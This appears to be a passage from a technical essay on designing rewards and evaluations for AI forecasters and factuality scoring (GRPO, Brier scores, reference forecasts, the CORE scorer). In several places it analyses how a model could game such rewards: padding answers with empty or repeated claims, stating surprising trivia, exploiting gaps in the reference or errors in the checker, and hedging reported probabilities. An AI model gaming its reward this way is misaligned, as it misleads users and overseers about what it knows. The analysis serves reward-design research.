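| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, empty | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, empty | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

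Without CORE, GPT-2's empty biographies scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2 gained much less from repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct claim about a person before it can repeat one.

In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false and then added empty sentences. Fewer than ten were enough to raise the falsified biographies' precision above the originals'. With CORE, the falsified versions never scored higher than the originals.

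CORE also lowers the scores of honest text. The score for Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't stop every way of inflating the score and that it depends on the accuracy of the inference models. They used it only to score text, so their results don't show what a model would learn if CORE were its reward.

CORE uses the weights to decide which claims to keep, but then counts every kept claim equally towards precision. This design probably lets "She was a physicist" count as much as an account of what she discovered, and an answer with one safe but specific fact could still score 100%. Adding up log-ratio gains would avoid this, but would require a probability for every claim from both the model and the reference.

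### Surprising but irrelevant claims

A claim can be surprising even if nobody wants to know it. Suppose a model is 99% sure that the little-known physicist was born on a Tuesday, and the reference assigns this a probability of one in seven. The claim gains 1.87 nats, more than five times as much as the informative claim in the table. A log-ratio reward could therefore lead the model to state trivia instead of platitudes.

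Even when every claim is on topic, the amount of information can be a poor guide to its value. The builder from the rain example covers the site when the chance of rain is above 40%. If the reference forecast is 30%, an honest forecast of 5% gains 0.20 nats and one of 45% gains only 0.05. But the 5% forecast doesn't change the builder's decision, since the site would be left uncovered at 30% too. The 45% forecast leads the builder to spend $400 on a cover and avoid an expected loss of $450. A designer who knows the user's decision can reward the money saved instead, but people rarely tell a chatbot what they will do with its answer.

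CORE has an option that multiplies each claim's weight by 1 if a language model judges it relevant and by 0 if not. Used in a reward, this option would be stricter than the small relevance bonus in Chen and colleagues' reward, because an irrelevant claim would add nothing to the reward, however surprising it was. It would probably remove general facts about physics from the biography, but it might not remove the weekday, because that is a fact about the right person.

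### Who supplies the reference?

A model that chooses its own claims can look for subjects on which the reference predicts poorly. Suppose every chemist knows a certain fact, but the reference gives it a probability of only 50%. A model that gives it 99% gains 0.64 nats, nearly twice the gain from the informative claim. If the reference had given it 98%, the model would have gained only 0.003 nats.

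Earthquake researchers face a similar problem with forecasters who choose when and where to make a prediction. In *Gambler's scores for earthquake prediction*, Zhuang treats each prediction as a bet of credits, and a baseline model sets the winnings. A correct prediction wins more credits if it was riskier, but only if the baseline is good. If the baseline ignores aftershocks, a forecaster can win by predicting another earthquake wherever one has just happened.

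The model also gains more from the checker's mistakes. Suppose the model makes up a false claim that has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of such claims. By stating 5% confidence, the model gains 0.15 nats on average from the made-up claim, compared with only 0.003 from the trivial but true one.

The model in training can't supply the reference, because it could increase its reward by assigning low probabilities to its own claims. A frozen copy from before training would prevent this, but then the model would get no reward for facts it had already learned, even if they were new to the user. The ideal reference is the user's own knowledge, which differs between a chemist and a schoolchild and is usually unknown. The most workable substitute seems to be a separate, fixed model given only the user's question and anything the user has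 said about their background. Pham and colleagues use a simple yes-or-no version of this test to reject sentences supported by the question alone. Gaps in a fixed reference would persist throughout training, so the designer would need to check which subjects the model in training shifts toward and improve the reference on those subjects.

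## Where does the reference forecast belong: in the reward, the training questions or the evaluation?

Rewarding a model for beating a reference forecast, by subtracting the forecast's score from the model's, changes which claims the model makes if it picks them itself. If someone else sets the questions, the model chooses only a probability, and the subtraction has no effect on what it learns.

Suppose the reward is *S*(*p*, *y*) − *S*(*b*, *y*), where *S* is a proper score, *p* the model's forecast, *b* the reference forecast and *y* the outcome. All the answers that GRPO samples for one question share the same *b* and *y*, so the subtraction takes the same number *r* off every reward. The group's mean falls by *r* too, which gives

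(*S*ᵢ − *r*) − (mean − *r*) = *S*ᵢ − mean.

A reference forecast of 30% earns a Brier reward of −0.09 on a dry day. Subtracting that from the rewards for the earlier forecasts of 10%, 30%, 30% and 70% leaves 0.08, 0, 0 and −0.40. With or without the subtraction, the first forecast's reward is 0.16 above the group's mean and the last is 0.32 below it. If the training algorithm doesn't subtract a group mean, subtracting the reference reward may make training more or less noisy, but the average update stays the same.

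Subtracting the score of the reference forecast *b* matters if the model may decline for a fixed reward of zero. Under the plain Brier reward, an honest forecast of probability *q* has an expected reward of −*q*(1 − *q*), so declining is better whenever the model is unsure. After the subtraction, the expected reward is (*q* − *b*)², which is never below zero.

### Dividing by the reference's loss

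A skill score is the fraction of the reference's loss that a forecaster removes, so it divides by that loss. Whether this division is safe in a reward depends on which loss the designer uses.

A forecast equal to the base rate *b* has an expected loss of *b*(1 − *b*), which the designer can calculate before the outcome is known. Dividing by this number scales every possible reward on a question by the same positive factor, so honest forecasts still earn the highest expected reward. But it changes how much each question counts. The divisor is 0.25 for a base rate of 50% and 0.0196 for a base rate of 2%, so the rarer event gets about 13 times the weight. This may suit a designer who cares about rare events, but one surprise can then dominate a batch. If a model forecasts the base rate of 2% and the event happens, the divided loss is 49, compared with 1 for a 50% forecast on a question with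 a 50% base rate.

Dividing by the loss that the reference actually suffered breaks honesty. A reference forecast of 30% loses 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Each unit of the model's squared error then costs about 2 points in the first case and 11 in the second, so the model should shift its forecast towards "no". The best report satisfies

odds of report = odds of belief × (odds of reference)².

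When the belief and the reference are both 30%, which is odds of 3/7, the best report has the cube of those odds, 0.079, or a probability of about 7%. A forecaster who knows only the base rate earns an average "skill" of 0.43 by reporting 7%.

The table compares these rewards with a bonus of *k* times the distance from the base rate. Under this bonus, the model maximizes its expected reward by overstating that distance by *k*/2, whatever its actual estimate, which adds *k*²/4 to the expected Brier score.

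| Reward | Best report if belief is 30% | Best report if belief is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 30% | 50% |
| Brier minus the reference's score | 30% | 50% |
| Brier divided by the expected reference loss | 30% | 50% |
| Brier divided by the realised reference loss | 7% | 16% |
| Brier plus a bonus with *k* = 0.1 | 25% or 35% | 55% |

(The reference is 30% throughout.)

Murphy showed in 1973 that skill scores can encourage hedging, that is, reporting something other than one's belief. One version may encourage considerable hedging. A version that scores whole collections of forecasts generally encourages only a modest amount, and is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more.

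In the rainy town example, scoring more days together brings the best report closer to what the forecaster believes. Suppose the forecaster believes 30% every day, the reference is also 30%, and the score is the forecaster's total loss divided by the reference's total loss. The best daily report is 7% when the score covers one day, 25.7% when it covers ten and 29.6% when it covers a hundred. This happens because the reference's total loss over many days hardly depends on any one outcome. A skill score is therefore nearly harmless over a large test set, but the same ratio makes a bad reward when it is calculated for each answer.

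### Why GRPO's scaling distorts a proper score

Standard GRPO cancels both kinds of division. All the answers to one question have the same divisor, which scales their rewards and the standard deviation of those rewards by the same factor, so it drops out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But the standard deviation also depends on the outcome, so dividing by it creates a distortion much like the one from dividing by the realised reference loss.

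When all the forecasts in a group are close to 30%, raising one by a percentage point increases its Brier reward by about 0.014 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.006 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 30%, these effects balance, because 0.3 × 0.014 equals 0.7 × 0.006. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two effects equally large. The higher forecast then gains one unit 30% of the time and loses one unit 70% of the time, so training pushes the forecasts down. In the same way, training pushes forecasts down at every probability below 50% and up at every probability above it. The log score has the same problem when a group's forecasts are close together.

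Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove a general version for questions with several possible outcomes. Subtracting the group mean only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the group size. With the division, and in the limit of large groups, the model instead learns towards a target proportional to

*q*ₖ/(σₖ + ε),

where *q*ₖ is the true probability of outcome *k*, σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards if *k* happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, σ is 7/3 times as large if the event happens, so the target is about 16% instead of 30%. Once the forecasts have moved to 16%, the target is about 7%, and it keeps falling. With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

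Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this overconfidence in yes-or-no questions. They first trained a toy model to choose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 question categories, with the log score as the reward. After training with standard GRPO, the model answered 1% for every category whose true rate was below 50% and 99% for every other category. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

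| Training | Toy model, ECE | Toy model, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. But the overconfident toy model had lost information as well as calibration, since it gave the same forecast for a category with a rate of 5% as for one with a rate of 45%. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its Brier score is about 0.245, compared with 0.167 for reporting the true rates. Extreme overconfidence can therefore make a model score almost as badly as a climatology forecaster, which would always say 50% here and score 0.25.

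Ye and colleagues tested the division on news events, using the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, which searched for articles before forecasting. They trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log reward. The division made both scores progressively worse, while accuracy remained similar. Most of the damage was to reliability rather than resolution, so the forecasts kept most of their information but became too extreme.

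The 2025 comparison of algorithms by Turtel and colleagues is harder to interpret. Among models trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions, the best used ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. But ReMax also had twice the learning rate of the GRPO runs, so the baseline may not explain its lead. After training on 110,000 questions, seven combined ReMax forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, almost the same as the 0.192 for GRPO without the division, which was slightly better calibrated. The sharp fall in extreme forecasts when they dropped the division is better evidence against it, because the runs with and without it differed in nothing else.

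Dropping the division has become common in this field. Chandak and colleagues, Igoe and colleagues, and Turtel and colleagues all did so, the last in a comparison of five scoring rules. Turtel and colleagues also removed the KL penalty because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the original model. A designer who keeps the division can't correct its effect by adding a reference forecast to the reward, because GRPO cancels any change that shifts or rescales all the rewards in a group.

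### Balancing the outcomes

A designer can also use base rates to choose the training questions. If only 10% of the events happen, always forecasting 10% gives an average Brier loss of 0.09, so even a perfect forecaster can improve on it by only 0.09. If the designer selects equal numbers of events that did and didn't happen, the best constant forecast becomes 50%, with a loss of 0.25, and an informative forecast can improve on it by more.

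Balancing true and false hypotheses within each class also removes a shortcut. In Igoe and colleagues' drug questions, exactly half of the hypotheses for each cell line are true, so a model gains nothing from learning that drugs affect some lines more often than others.

A model that is well calibrated on balanced questions can be miscalibrated when events occur at their natural frequency. Suppose that on balanced questions a model says 80% half the time and 20% half the time, and the events happen at those rates. It therefore says 80% for four fifths of the events that happen and for one fifth of those that don't. If the base rate is 10% when the model is used, only 31% of the events it forecasts at 80% will happen, and only 3% of those it forecasts at 20%.

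| | Balanced test | In use | In use, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| Climatology's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Skill | 36% | −78% | 17% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The correction multiplies the odds of each forecast by the odds of the new base rate and divides them by the odds of the old one. Here that means dividing the forecast's odds by nine, which turns a forecast of 80% into 31%. The correction requires a good estimate of the base rate in use and assumes that the designer selected questions by outcome alone.

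Medical statisticians know this problem well. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with logistic regression. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, reviews several such studies. In one, common corrections didn't improve AUROC but led models to overestimate risk systematically. In another, resampling could improve apparent discrimination for some algorithms, but the resulting models often predicted too many events.

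There seems to be no comparable experiment on language models that varies only the balance of the training questions. Strong effects are naturally rare, but Bereket and Leskovec also balanced their gene questions and used the clearest available "no" cases. Their models' good calibration therefore applies to an artificial mixture of questions. When they stated the true frequency in the prompt as a possible remedy, the untrained model's forecasts got worse.

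Designers can also change the base rate by accident. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by December, and 20 of them will resolve yes, spread evenly through the year. By the end of June, ten will have resolved yes and none can have resolved no, so a training set built from the resolved questions at that point would have a base rate of 100%. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their Polymarket test by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they built the set.

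### Dropping easy questions and opening up the answers

Near-certain questions teach little, because the sampled forecasts are often identical and give GRPO nothing to compare. Igoe and colleagues excluded genes that nearly all cancer cells need, and drew their targets from 2,480 genes that are each needed by 2% to 50% of cell lines. They didn't test the effect of this filter separately.

Filtering by a reference forecast is safer than filtering by outcome. If a designer drops every question on which the reference is below 5% or above 95%, the true probabilities of the remaining questions don't change, provided the model can see the information behind the reference. The model may still do badly on near-certain questions after deployment, because it has never practised forecasting probabilities like 1%. Filtering this way also works against dividing by the expected reference loss, because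 it removes the rare events to which the division gives extra weight.

A question can also be too easy because its text reveals the answer. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they selected for training had this problem before editing. Their model got worse when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions. It did better when trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

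The same researchers prefer open-ended questions, because a model that reasons badly can easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly but seldom produces the right name. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open-ended ones, or 10,000 of each. They scored open-ended answers with RLCR's reward, for which higher is better.

| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
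|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.004 |
| Both | 0.065 |
| Open-ended | 0.086 |

Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, while training on a mixture of the two formats improved forecasts on both. This suggests that a model should be trained on the kinds of question it will face. However, the training questions differed in more than format. The yes-or-no questions came from a prediction market and spanned five years, so the model may have already known many of the outcomes, while the open-ended ones came from recent news articles.

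Designers can also ask about the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events, asking about each one either once or on several dates before the outcome, which gave 3,965 forecasts in total. Asking repeatedly lowered the Brier score, which they calculated by adding up the squared errors for every possible answer, from 0.668 to 0.626 on new events. The score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The extra dates add no new outcomes, but they show the model how much the evidence should change its forecast at each stage.

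### What an evaluation should report

The reference forecast is most useful in the evaluation, where it can't distort what the model learns. A report on a trained forecaster should start with the base rate of the test questions and the Brier score of a climatology forecast, preferably one that uses the base rate of earlier questions. Using the earlier rate barely changes the score when the two rates are similar. In the study of five scoring rules, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. Always forecasting 27.0% would have scored 0.2040 on the test, compared with 0.2038 for 28.5%, the best constant in hindsight.

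The report should then give the model's Brier score and skill, followed by reliability and resolution, with the binning method stated. AUROC is a useful check because it doesn't depend on bins. The report should also give all of these for the untrained model, to show whether training improved the information in the forecasts or only their general level.

The report should also state coverage, the share of questions for which the model gave a forecast. Evaluators can score each missing forecast as if the model had given the reference forecast, which earns zero skill. Assigning a fixed loss of 0.25 instead is harsher when the base rate is far from 50%.

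All of these figures should also be reported separately for each class of question, with that class's base rate as the reference. Igoe and colleagues come closest to this standard. The table shows results for their trained model that answers immediately, with skill calculated from their Brier scores.

| | Drug effects | Gene dependency | Genetic variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
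| Climatology's Brier score | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| Skill | 14% | 29% | 26% |
| Reliability | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Resolution | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Because the researchers set the base rate at 50%, the table doesn't show how the model would do at natural frequencies. Evaluators who balance a test should therefore also report results with the "yes" and "no" cases weighted to match the base rate expected in use.

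Confidence intervals should treat all forecasts about one event as a single observation, since they share an outcome. Ye and colleagues did this by resampling whole events. In their tests, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's when both had the same news articles and 0.035 better when neither had any, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on reading the news.
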